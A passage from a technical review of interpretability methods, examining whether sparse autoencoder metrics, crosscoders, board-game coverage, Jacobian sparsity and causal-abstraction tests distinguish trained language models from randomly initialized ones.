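The first premise is plausible, and Adebayo and colleagues relied on a similar one when they tested saliency maps. But it holds only where training has changed what the network represents. If the lowest layers of a trained model mostly pass on token identity, as random layers do, an accurate method should give similar results for the trained and random layers.

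The second premise depends on what "results" means. Heap and colleagues found similar average scores, but their entropy results suggest that the latents differ.

A program that measures sharpness might give a photograph of a garden and a photograph of a car park the same score, 9 out of 10. The equal scores show that the photographs are similarly sharp. They aren't evidence that the camera records gardens and car parks identically, because the program doesn't measure what is in the photographs.

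The argument makes the same mistake. Its conclusion follows only if "results" means the same thing in both premises. If it means latents, the first premise is reasonable, but the experiments do not establish the second. If it means average scores, the second premise is roughly true, at least in the larger models, but the first is false, because a method can find different things in two networks and describe them equally well.

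A similar argument about the scores does work. A high score is almost no evidence that a latent reflects learned computation if latents in a random network score high nearly as often as latents that do. Suppose that 85% of latents that reflect learned computation score above some threshold, and 80% of latents in a random network do too. A high score then multiplies the odds that a latent reflects learned computation by 0.85/0.80, or about 1.06. If the odds were even before, the probability rises from 50% to 51.5%.

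This leaves open whether SAEs find learned computation, but it removes what many people took to be the evidence that they do. Anyone who claims that they do needs a different kind of evidence.

### What a random network computes

A defender of SAEs can also reply that a random network does compute something, since its layers transform the input in a definite way. On this view, an SAE is meant to find sparse structure in the activations, whether or not training produced it. If layer 24 of a random transformer has a direction for the token "tasks", then a latent for "tasks" is a correct finding. Heap and colleagues concede in the 2026 version that their SAEs may be describing random networks accurately.

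This is a good defence of the SAE's accuracy, but it implies that an SAE alone cannot show what a network has learned. A latent that accurately describes the activations might have been there before training, so researchers would have to show separately that the untrained network lacks it.

Another reply is that a feature of the data becomes a feature of the model once later layers use it. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) studied how Pythia-160M completes sentences such as "The teachers near the desk", which need "are" rather than "is". Two of the latents that contributed most to the completion fire on plural nouns. That "teachers" is plural is a fact about English, and a random network may well carry enough information for a latent to fire on the word, but only the trained network uses such information to choose the verb.

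The way SAEs are trained supports this reply. SAE training ignores a latent's effects on the model's output, so effects that match what the latent responds to can't come from fitting the statistics of the text and must reflect the model. But the reply applies only to latents with such effects, and auto-interpretability scores based on activations do not identify those latents.

### From the autoencoders to the metrics

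Heap and colleagues changed their main claim between the two versions of their paper. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they write that random and trained transformers "produce similarly interpretable SAE latents". In its introduction, they argue that SAEs do not always distinguish trained models from random ones and so offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. They add that many latents probably reflect the text and the architecture.

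The conclusion of the same version makes a weaker claim, that interpretable latents do not *necessarily* mean that an SAE has found the model's computational structure. It also mentions the possibility that existing evaluations fail to capture how abstract the latents are.

The 2026 version makes this possibility its main claim. It now criticizes the aggregate metrics, as its title indicates, and a discussion of limitations states what the results do not show. The new claim fits the evidence better because the entropy results, which were already in the 2025 version, fit poorly with a claim that SAEs cannot distinguish the networks but are expected if the metrics are at fault.

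Critics who cite the single-token latents of random networks as a refutation are therefore mostly responding to the earlier version. For the later version, those latents explain why the metrics fail. The 2025 recommendation to test interpretability methods on randomly initialized models is sound under either version.

### Matching latents between trained and random models

If the scores can't show which latents come from training, one could try to count how many of a trained model's latents would also exist in an untrained copy.

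Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in one GPT-2 SAE reconstruct common single tokens. Random networks have plenty of such latents, so this range is a first guess at the share that an untrained network could match. But it may be too high. Bricken and colleagues argue that a single-token latent in a small dictionary can stand for many latents that the dictionary has no room for. For example, one latent seems to fire on every word beginning with the token "P", but in larger dictionaries it splits into many latents that fire on "P" in different contexts and have different effects on the output. Over a hundred latents in one of their larger dictionaries respond mainly to "the". An untrained network might match the coarse latent but have nothing like the contextual ones.

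A more direct approach is to compare the two dictionaries. In an online discussion of SAEs on random networks, a commenter recalled that the MMCS was above 0.95 between dictionaries from different seeds on the same trained model, but below 0.3 between dictionaries from a trained and a randomized model. These figures are unpublished, and the commenter did not have the data at hand.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that the latents differ. If we rotate every activation vector by 60 degrees in the example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, an SAE fitted to the rotated vectors can have the same three latents, firing on the same inputs at the same strengths. But each new direction is 60 degrees from the nearest old one, so the MMCS is 0.5. In 512 dimensions with 32,768 latents, a random rotation would reduce the MMCS to roughly 0.2, the value for unrelated directions.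 Two dictionaries can therefore have an MMCS below 0.3 even if their latents fire on exactly the same inputs.

The two figures are not comparable, because only the dictionaries from different seeds describe the same activation vectors. If the randomized model keeps the trained embeddings, it shares coordinates with the trained model at the input, so the comparison is more meaningful in early layers than in late ones.

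Bricken and colleagues compare two latents by correlating their activations on a fixed set of tokens. For each latent in a one-layer transformer, they found the most correlated latent in a second one trained from a different seed. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The obvious next step is to repeat this for a trained model and a randomized one, with the seed-to-seed figure as the benchmark.

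The result would depend on dictionary size, because of splitting. Suppose that the random network has one latent for every "the" and the trained network has four, each covering a different quarter of the occurrences. If the latents are rare and simply on or off, the correlation between one of the four and the random network's latent is √(1/4), or 0.5. With a hundred latents for "the", it is 0.1. A researcher who required a correlation of 0.7 would count all of these latents as new, although the random network already has a latent for the token and training adds only the context. Reporting both the correlation and whether one latent's active tokens are a subset of the other's would be more informative.

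Correlated activations do not guarantee similar effects either. The two "pone" latents had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their direct effects on output scores across the vocabulary were negatively correlated. Bricken and colleagues explain that the full stop was the only token whose score the latents strongly affected in both models, and that the other effects were mostly interference on tokens that were unlikely anyway.

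### Following latents through training

Checkpoints saved during training offer another way to separate old latents from new ones, and they avoid the need to match separate dictionaries. Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that rebuilds the activations of several models from one shared set of latents. For a token x and a set of checkpoints θ, it computes

f(x) = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ a^θ(x) + b_enc)

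â^θ(x) = W_dec^θ f(x) + b_dec^θ

Here a^θ(x) is the activation vector at checkpoint θ, and σ sets small values to zero. Each latent has one activation pattern, f, across all checkpoints, but a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint. The sparsity penalty multiplies a latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction, so the crosscoder shortens the direction at checkpoints where the latent does not help reconstruction. A latent that exists only in the trained model should have a decoder length near zero at step 0.

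Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation by using linear probes to predict, from a single checkpoint's activations, whether a latent was active. The probe's error tended to be lower when the latent's decoder vector at that checkpoint was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

The main experiments covered the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 latents for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. Ge and colleagues used 32 of the published checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000, 20 of them from before step 10,000. The crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as SAEs fitted to that checkpoint alone.

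Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed at initialization, dropped sharply and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, and most of these persisted. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents and latents sensitive to the wider context came later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Among 100 latents that emerged during training, those that peaked later tended to receive higher complexity ratings from Claude, though the correlation was only 0.31.

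In the two lowest layers of Pythia-160M, most latents existed from initialization, while most middle layers showed both patterns. This is the closest published answer to how many latents would exist without training. It also supports the exception to the first premise of the sceptical argument, because SAEs on those two layers should look similar before and after training.

The crosscoders also show the problem with MMCS in practice. Around step 1,000, most latents became nearly orthogonal to their earlier directions. The crosscoder could still match them because it identifies latents by when they fire. MMCS would have missed many of these matches, even between checkpoints of a single model.

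The results are hard to read as a count of learned latents. A crosscoder must give each latent one activation pattern for all of training, so if a latent for every "the" gradually narrowed to "the" in mathematical prose, the crosscoder would probably show an old latent fading and a new one emerging. Ge and colleagues saw some splitting of this general kind among very active latents. Also, a latent that emerges after step 1,000 may result from changes in the embeddings rather than in the layers above them. One could test this by combining the final embeddings with the step-0 layers and checking which emergent latents appear.

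*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including some from Pythia, and measures how each latent's causal effect on a task is divided among the checkpoints. Latents kept becoming more abstract and less tied to specific tokens after accuracy on the task had stopped improving. But some latents tied to specific tokens also affected the task, including one that fires on the fragment "man", both in the noun and in "manned aircraft". About 52% of its effect fell at the checkpoint after 1 billion training tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. A random network could easily have a latent with this activation pattern, but the trained network uses it, at least at some stages. The comparison can't show whether the latent existed at initialization, because the earliest of the three checkpoints had already been trained on a billion tokens.

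Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint gives similar results. *Sparse Features Through Time* reports that latents can be matched between SAEs on different checkpoints of Pythia-70M, and that simpler latents appear first. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) finds that latents for particular semantic categories emerge at fairly clear points in training and at certain model sizes.

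Another way to avoid depending on sample text is to fit a dictionary to the weights. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for the unembedding matrix, with one dictionary shared across checkpoints. Because the fit uses no text, repeated tokens in a sample cannot create a latent. The dictionaries explain 92% of the variance for Pythia-160M and 86% for Pythia-1B. In a separate analysis without sparse latents, the main directions of the matrix moved most between steps 128 and 512, after the initialization latents of Ge and colleagues dropped and before most new ones formed. The final weights still reflect the training text, but text can affect the latents only through training.

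### Random networks as a statistical test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the problem as one of statistical inference. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "active" regions because they had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests. In interpretability, a dead salmon is an explanation that a method finds in a network containing no relevant mechanism.

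The proposed remedy is to run the same method on B randomized networks and count how many do at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

T is any measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy or a dictionary's average interpretability score, and T_obs is its value for the trained network. If the trained network scores 0.85 and 12 of 20 random models score at least as much, p is 13/21, or 0.62. If none of them did, p would be 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 random models.

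The paper applies the test to linear probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than chance at every layer, but none were significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already available from the tokens, but the paper argues that a trained model deserves credit only for what it adds to a random one. The sentiment probes used only 1,000 sentences, so the test could have missed a real difference.

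This test would be hard to pass with Heap and colleagues' design, even if SAEs worked perfectly. The lowest possible p-value is 1/2 with one random draw of each kind, and 1/6 with the five seeds they used for Pythia-70M. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 draws, or 1,330 GPU hours for Pythia-6.9B at their estimate of 70 GPU hours per version. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several null models need only a single forward pass, but this helps little here because each randomized network needs a new SAE.

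One suggested null model, a random rotation of the activations, needs little compute but would be the wrong way to test whether latents describe learned computation, because it can leave the latents and their scores unchanged. Randomizing one block of layers at a time would be more useful because it would show which learned layers a latent depends on.

Passing the test would still not show that a particular dictionary is the right description of the network. According to the paper, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. It includes SAEs among the methods with this problem, because many sparse decompositions may fit the same activations. Comparing scores with those of a random network shows whether the trained model has something extra, but not which of two dictionaries is right when both capture it.

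The paper argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as random baselines and limits on the capacity of probes, are themselves statistical remedies. This is its reply to the view that statistics are irrelevant and better methods will remove the false findings. It is also reasonable to judge explanations by whether they are useful in practice, but if a dictionary helps with some task, it's still worth checking whether a dictionary from a random network helps as much.

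The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Much work with SAEs is exploratory. For instance, Bricken and colleagues were puzzled by a third base64 latent until they noticed that it fires on strings that encode ordinary text. They could notice this without a random network, but they would need one to claim that an untrained model has no such latent.

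## Which evaluations separate trained from untrained models

The information that a dictionary evaluation uses largely determines what it can show about training. Explained variance uses only the activations at one layer, and auto-interpretability scores also use the text that produced those activations. Other tests use the layers above the dictionary, the map from one layer to the next, or known facts about the input, such as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard.

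### Scores that use only activations and text

Suppose we fit an SAE to layer 12 of the trained Pythia-6.9B and then re-randomize every layer above it. The model's predictions become useless, but the activations at layer 12 don't change, so the SAE's latents keep the same descriptions and scores. A latent that fires on passages about funerals still does, although the layers above can no longer use it to predict a word like "burial".

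A score based only on activations and text cannot show that a model uses a latent, because the calculation leaves out the layers that would have to use the latent. More passages, a better explainer model or harder negatives would not change this.

Such scores can still be evidence about the layers below. Combining token entropy with a fuzzing score, or using negative examples that contain the same token, can help show that a latent depends on context in a way that random layers are unlikely to produce. But a network may compute things it never uses, so whether training produced a latent and whether the model uses it are separate questions.

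### Effects on the model's output

SAE training never uses the weights above the dictionary, so Bricken and colleagues could use them roughly as a held-out test set. If a latent's effects on the output match what it responds to, the match must come from the model.

They looked for such matches in three ways, and one of their examples was a latent that fires on Arabic script.

The quickest check uses logit weights. A logit is the score that the model gives a vocabulary item before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a latent with decoder direction d_i in the MLP, the logit weights are

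d_i W_down π L W_unembed

W_down is the MLP's output matrix, π and L approximate the normalization step before the output, and W_unembed is the unembedding matrix. The result is one number per vocabulary item, an estimate of how much the latent raises or lowers that item's logit. For the Arabic latent, most of these numbers are near zero. A small separate group far above zero consists of Arabic characters and the fragments the tokenizer uses to build them.

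Logit weights can overstate a latent's importance. They may be too small to matter once multiplied by realistic activations, or the latent may fire only where other latents make those tokens very unlikely. The approximation of the normalization step may also be poor. Ablation avoids these problems by changing the activations and running the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues subtracted the latent's contribution at every token,

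x ← x − f_i(x) d_i

where f_i(x) is the latent's activation, and recorded how the probability of each actual next token changed. In a short Arabic passage, removing the latent made every Arabic token less likely and the full stop more likely. The changes were larger where the latent had been more active.

The last check, pinned sampling, tests how a latent affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues held a latent at its highest observed value while the model generated text. Their prompt was the numbers from 1 to 10, which has an obvious continuation, so any change of subject would be easy to see. The generated text matched their interpretation of the latent.

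Latents in a random network also affect the output. Ablating the "trainers" latent in a step-0 model would shift logits across the vocabulary, perhaps by as much as a similar ablation in a trained model. The size of an effect is therefore poor evidence of training. The two networks should differ in whether the effect fits what the latent responds to.

The test in which Claude guessed a latent's likely next tokens from its description measures this fit. For each latent, Claude judged 100 tokens, half chosen at random and half from those with the latent's 10th to 60th strongest logit weights. The shuffled model's latents were bound to score at chance, so their result is a baseline for latents with no learned effects rather than a finding about random networks.

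Other kinds of randomized model may not score at chance on the downstream test, so it's safer to run the test on them than to assume the result. If the random layers lie between a trained embedding matrix and a trained unembedding matrix, the residual stream still connects the two directly, and this connection may carry some of what the model learned about which words follow which. A latent for "tasks" could then favour sensible next words even though every layer is random. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so at initialization each token's vector tends to favour that same token as the next one. A latent for "trainers" in a random GPT-2 would probably promote "trainers", and a careless test would count this as a match.

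Passing the test also doesn't show that a latent is sophisticated. A latent that fires on every "P" and promotes common continuations of "P" has learned effects that fit its meaning, but Bricken and colleagues point out that the model could achieve this with simple statistics about pairs of tokens.

The argument from unused weights is weaker when the output influences which latents a researcher examines. In a random network with 32,768 latents, the logit weights for the word "burial" are essentially random numbers, and the largest of that many draws from a normal distribution is about 4 standard deviations above the average. Anyone who searches for the latent that most promotes "burial" will therefore find one that seems to promote it strongly. Its description will probably have nothing to do with funerals, but if descriptions are vague enough, some of these chance finds will look meaningful.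 Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing latents based on what they respond to and only then looking at their effects. The argument is also weaker for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, because their training does use the later weights.

### Why loss recovered fails on a random model

Loss recovered also depends on the later layers, but it can't separate trained networks from random ones. Its denominator is the loss when the activations are replaced with zeros minus the loss with the original activations. This difference measures how much the activations contribute to prediction, so it is large in a trained model but close to zero in an untrained one, where the activations don't help the model predict.

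A model that gives every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.82. An untrained model does exactly this when its activations are replaced with zeros, if its bias terms are zero, as they usually are at initialization. With its real activations, it makes random guesses instead, and its loss is about the same or slightly higher. The following losses are invented, except for the trained model's, which were used earlier to explain the measure.

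| Model | Zeros | Original activations | Reconstruction | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 12.00 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 97% |
| Untrained, one random draw | 10.82 | 10.90 | 10.89 | 88% |
| Untrained, another draw | 10.82 | 10.81 | 10.83 | −100% |

The 88% score is high because the original activations in that row do more harm than zeros, and the reconstruction preserves most of that harm. In the last row, differences of 0.01 produce a score of −100%. Neither result is meaningful, so Heap and colleagues interpret the score only for the trained model.

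One could instead compare the model's output probabilities with and without the reconstruction, regardless of which token comes next. That comparison would work for a random network, but close agreement would only show that the reconstruction is accurate enough to preserve the outputs, and SAEs already reconstruct the activations of random networks well.

Even on a trained model, loss recovered measures the dictionary as a whole. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues study most closely recovers 79% of the MLP's contribution to the loss, and their largest one recovers 94.5%. They warn that zeroing the MLP is probably an especially bad baseline. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP. A few hundred latents for common tokens might also account for much of a high score, which would then be poor evidence about the thousands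 of others.

### Known facts about a game board

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a good dictionary for ordinary text should contain. Board games come closer to providing one. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models that predict the next move in game transcripts. One learned from 16 million human chess games, and the other from 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, players place discs on a board and flip any opposing discs that they trap between their own.

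The transcripts list only the moves, so a model has to infer the board position to predict legal moves. Earlier research had found that linear probes could read the position from both models' activations.

Karvonen and colleagues defined yes-or-no properties of the board, such as whether a white knight stands on f3. They used 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello (two colours of disc on 64 squares). They fitted SAEs to the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers and measured how well the latents matched these properties.

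Coverage considers one latent at a time. A latent counts as on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. Its precision for a property is the share of its "on" positions where the property holds, and its recall is the share of positions with the property where it is on. These combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each property, Karvonen and colleagues find the highest F1 score of any latent. Coverage is the average of these scores, so a dictionary with a perfect detector for every property would score 1.

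Board reconstruction uses the latents together. From 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues identified every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property held whenever at least one of its latents was on, and computed the F1 score of the whole predicted board. The best scores for each kind of model were as follows.

| Game and measure | SAE, random weights | SAE, trained weights | Linear probe |
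|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The trained models' dictionaries recover most of the board, while those of the random models recover almost none of it. This difference is far larger than any in the fuzzing scores.

The random models may get their low scores without any knowledge of the board. A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of positions where the property holds, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For a property that holds in a tenth of positions, this is 0.18. At most 32 of the 768 chess properties can hold at once, compared with 64 of the 128 Othello properties on a full board, so such scores should be higher in Othello, as they are in the table.

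The Othello reconstruction score of 0.08 may have an equally simple explanation. Each token in an Othello transcript names the square of the latest disc, so a latent for that token correctly indicates that the player who just moved has a disc there. If the dictionary contains only such latents, then on a board with n discs its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/n, which gives an F1 of 2/(n + 1). This F1 averages about 0.08 over a full game, from 5 discs to 64. The agreement could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect from a network that preserves the current token and computes little else.

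For chess, Karvonen and colleagues used the activations from just before White's move, where the transcript has a move number and a full stop. These don't identify any piece or square, which may be why the random model's reconstruction score is only 0.01.

Auto-interpretability involves finding a description that fits a given latent, and an accurate one always exists if the latent fires on only one token. Coverage involves finding a latent that fits a fixed description, so a dictionary doesn't score higher just because its latents are simple. The board properties also depend on many earlier moves. A disc placed on the tenth move may have changed colour several times by the fortieth, and no single token in the transcript gives its current colour.

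Heap and colleagues object that board games are very different from language. Words for particular concepts are rare, so text already has a sparse structure that matches meaning. Their example is "serendipitous", which seldom appears but indicates a particular idea when it does. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork (a knight attacking two pieces at once) need not be rare in the same way. An SAE trained on a random chess model might therefore do badly even though one trained on a random language model does well.

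This is a fair objection to using the board-game result against their own, since the two findings concern different data and different scores, and both can be right. It also explains well why the board-game test works. An SAE on a random network can recover whatever sparse structure the input already has, so a test of learning needs properties that the input does not already contain in that form. Rarity alone isn't the obstacle, since a white knight stands on f3 in only a minority of positions. It matters more that the network has to compute the property.

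Text also has properties like this, such as whether a quotation is still open, which of two people a pronoun refers to, and whether a sentence is inside a negation. Part of speech would be a poor choice because it can usually be guessed from the word alone. Using Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks, a classifier tagged words with 94% accuracy. A list of known facts therefore separates trained from untrained networks only if the facts are hard to guess from the current token.

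Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on what researchers thought to put on the list, so a dictionary could contain many excellent latents for other things without scoring any higher. Neither score depends on the later layers, so randomizing the last two layers of the chess model would leave both unchanged, even though the model could no longer choose a legal move. The result is good evidence that training taught the first six layers to track the board, but it doesn't show that the later layers use these latents.

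### Sparse connections across an MLP

Even with readable latents, a network would be hard to follow if every latent in one layer depended on every latent in the layer before. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compare this to a function in a computer program that takes 32,000 arguments, which is almost impossible to reason about, whereas a function with five can be understandable. They therefore train SAEs in which both the latents' activations and the connections between latents are sparse.

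Their method fits two TopK SAEs at once, one to the input x of an MLP and one to its output y. Together with the MLP, the SAEs define a function from input latents to output latents. The decoder of the input SAE turns the latents s_x into an activation vector, the MLP processes this vector, and the encoder of the output SAE turns the result into latents s_y. The Jacobian of this function is the table of its slopes,

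J_ij = ∂s_y,i / ∂s_x,j

so J_ij is the rate at which output latent i changes with input latent j. An entry of zero means that a small change in the input latent has no effect on the output latent. The training loss is

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij|

The two MSE terms are mean squared reconstruction errors, and λ controls how strongly training favors sparse connections. Setting λ to zero gives two ordinary SAEs. With k = 32 active latents on each side, at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries of the Jacobian can be nonzero at any token.

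Two Jacobians with 1,024 active entries each can have the same overall connection strength but different penalties. In one, 32 entries equal 1 and the rest are 0. In the other, every entry has an absolute value of 0.177. Overall strength, measured by the sum of squares, is 32 for both. But the sum of absolute values is 32 for the first and 181 for the second, so the penalty is almost six times larger when every latent slightly affects every other one.

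A full Jacobian for a batch of 1,000 tokens could have a trillion entries, so Farnik and colleagues calculate only the entries for active latents, using an explicit formula. Training a pair of SAEs this way on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

On Pythia-410M, a λ of about 0.5 made the Jacobian much sparser with only a small loss in reconstruction quality. This greatly changed how the latents connect, but their scores on fuzzing, the most common measure of interpretability, stayed about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

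Farnik and colleagues then repeated the experiment on transformers with re-initialized weights. They measured the share of Jacobian entries above various thresholds over 10 million tokens, at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The trained models had substantially sparser Jacobians than the random ones. Adding the penalty also increased sparsity much more in the trained models, which suggests that trained models have sparse connections for the method to find.

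A sparse Jacobian from these SAEs is weak evidence on its own, because their training rewards sparsity. The stronger evidence is that the same penalty increases sparsity less in random networks. Ordinary SAEs provide a cleaner test because nothing in their loss encourages sparse connections. With ordinary SAEs, the trained model's Jacobian was also sparser than the random model's, but only somewhat. If this difference is reliable, researchers could look for it in existing pairs of SAEs.

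Weight scale might account for part of the difference between trained and re-initialized MLPs, since they can differ in how strongly they amplify their input. Doubling every entry of a Jacobian moves more of them above a fixed threshold without changing the pattern of connections. Using several thresholds reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A measure that ignores scale, such as the share of the total absolute value in the largest tenth of the entries, would avoid it.

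A slope describes only small changes, so a latent with a slope of zero could still matter if it were switched off completely. Farnik and colleagues checked this by subtracting 1 from input latents, whose median activation was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the slope almost exactly predicted the change in the output latent, because most of the relationships are nearly linear.

The method covers one MLP at a time, and a sparse connection to an output latent does not show that later layers use that latent. Farnik and colleagues call the comparison with random networks preliminary. Three of them also worked on the paper by Heap and colleagues, so no independent group has confirmed the result in the sources reviewed here. Still, it is the most direct counterexample to the idea that SAE-based measures cannot distinguish trained transformers from random ones. Unlike the board-game test, it uses ordinary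 text and needs no list of concepts.

### Causal tests with a fitted map

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), shows that even a test that intervenes on the network and observes the output is unreliable if the intervention includes a flexible component that researchers fit to the desired result.

They study causal abstraction, which treats a network as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. One of their tasks uses sentences that introduce two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stop just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The correct next word is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

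To test whether a language model has such a variable, researchers run the model on two sentences in which the variable has different values. They copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds the variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output switches to the name the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which it does.

Nobody knows which part of the activations to transfer, so researchers train an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts the activation vector h into new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates of φ(h) and convert the result back with the inverse of φ. Training adjusts φ so that the model's outputs after the swap agree with the algorithm as often as possible. Earlier work usually used a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

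Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, a suitable map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet certain conditions. The set of inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every input must produce a different activation vector at every layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables and must solve the task.

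Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformers satisfy the second condition, and Sutter and colleagues show that it almost surely holds at initialization. If every sentence produces a distinct vector, a flexible enough map can in effect recognize the sentence and replace its vector with one that leads to the desired answer. The map then contains the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

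The theorem only covers networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that can't. With a deep non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect for randomly initialized Pythia models, which cannot do the task, at every size tested from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters can't do it either, and they scored slightly lower than the random ones. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models' activations become concentrated in few directions late in training, and that this makes the information harder for the map to extract.

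A small MLP gave a similar result on a task with four short vectors. The network has to decide whether the first pair matches if and only if the second pair does. With the most complex map, a random MLP reached over 80%.

A causal test can be worse than a fuzzing score at separating trained from untrained networks. Bricken and colleagues avoid this weakness in their tests on single latents because they do not fit the latent's direction to the output. They first fix the direction by reconstructing activations, then observe its effect on the output.

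### Restrictions that restore the test

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map came close to perfect accuracy on Pythia-410M only when the model was fully trained. The map's accuracy rose during training much as the model's own did, and the model began to improve around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map was near-perfect at every checkpoint, including the first.

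Using only linear maps therefore restores most of the difference between trained and random networks. But this assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some information nonlinearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even they may learn part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear result is more faithful, and they advise choosing the map case by case.

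The number of layers the map needs also helps separate trained from untrained models. At initialization, perfect accuracy required a deeper map, but as training went on, maps with one or two non-linear layers eventually reached it. Reporting accuracy for a range of maps would show this difference, which a single accuracy from a powerful map hides. Probing researchers faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and, as Sutter and colleagues note, never settled how to resolve it.

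Causal tests that involve fitting should routinely include new inputs, which provide a stricter check. In the main experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the test sentences were new, but the names in them were not. When they trained a map with one set of names and tested it with another, accuracy was low. A map that had found a general variable for "first or second person named" should have worked for any names, so this failure suggests that the map had learned something specific to the training names.

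The simplest safeguard is to fit the same kind of map to a randomly initialized copy of the network and report both accuracies. If the random copy reaches 99%, then 99% for the trained model is not evidence of what it learned. The same control applies to probing and to causal editing with latents, where random directions in the dictionary provide a further baseline.

The table lists the evaluations and their results on randomized models. In the last column, "not reported" means the experiments described here covered only trained models.

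| Evaluation | What it uses | Result on randomized models | Run on randomized models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Activations | Often similar to trained models | Yes, Pythia (Heap and colleagues) |
| Fuzzing and detection | Activations and text | Often similar average scores | Yes, Pythia (Heap and colleagues) |
| Token entropy with fuzzing score | Activations and text | Few or no latents with both high | Yes, Pythia-6.9B (Heap and colleagues) |
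| Same-token negatives | Activations and text | Single-token latents still pass | In part, one-layer model (Bricken and colleagues) |
| Coverage and board reconstruction | Activations and known facts about the input | Far below trained models | Yes, chess and Othello (Karvonen and colleagues) |
| Loss recovered | Later layers and the true next token | Not meaningful | Yes, but uninformative (Heap and colleagues) |
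| Predicting outputs from logit weights | Later weights and the latent's description | At chance | Yes, one-layer model (Bricken and colleagues) |
| Ablation and pinned sampling | Later layers and the latent's interpretation | Effects should not fit the interpretation | Not reported |
| Jacobian sparsity | The map across an MLP | Less sparse than in trained models | Yes, two Pythia models (Farnik and colleagues) |
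| Causal alignment, linear map | Later layers and a map fitted to the output | Well below the fully trained model | Yes, Pythia-410M (Sutter and colleagues) |
| Causal alignment, deep non-linear map | Later layers and a map fitted to the output | Near-perfect | Yes, Pythia up to 410M (Sutter and colleagues) |

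## Randomizing the dictionary instead of the model

Heap and colleagues showed that a dictionary can score well even when the language model has learned nothing. Every SAE they compared was fully trained, so their experiments don't show how much of a score depends on training the dictionary itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and held part of the SAE at random values. They report that these partly random SAEs match ordinary ones on interpretability, probing and causal editing. Their tables support a weaker claim, and the best-performing baseline is much less random than its name suggests.

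### Three baselines

Ordinary training adjusts both the encoder direction and the decoder direction of each latent. The three baselines restrict one or the other.

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still change | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | Decoder directions | The encoder | The score does not require learned decoder directions |
| Frozen Encoder | Encoder directions | Activation thresholds and the decoder | The score does not require learning what each latent responds to |
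| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Decoder directions, to within a cosine of 0.8 of their start | The encoder, and the decoder within that limit | The score does not require decoder directions to move far from a random start |

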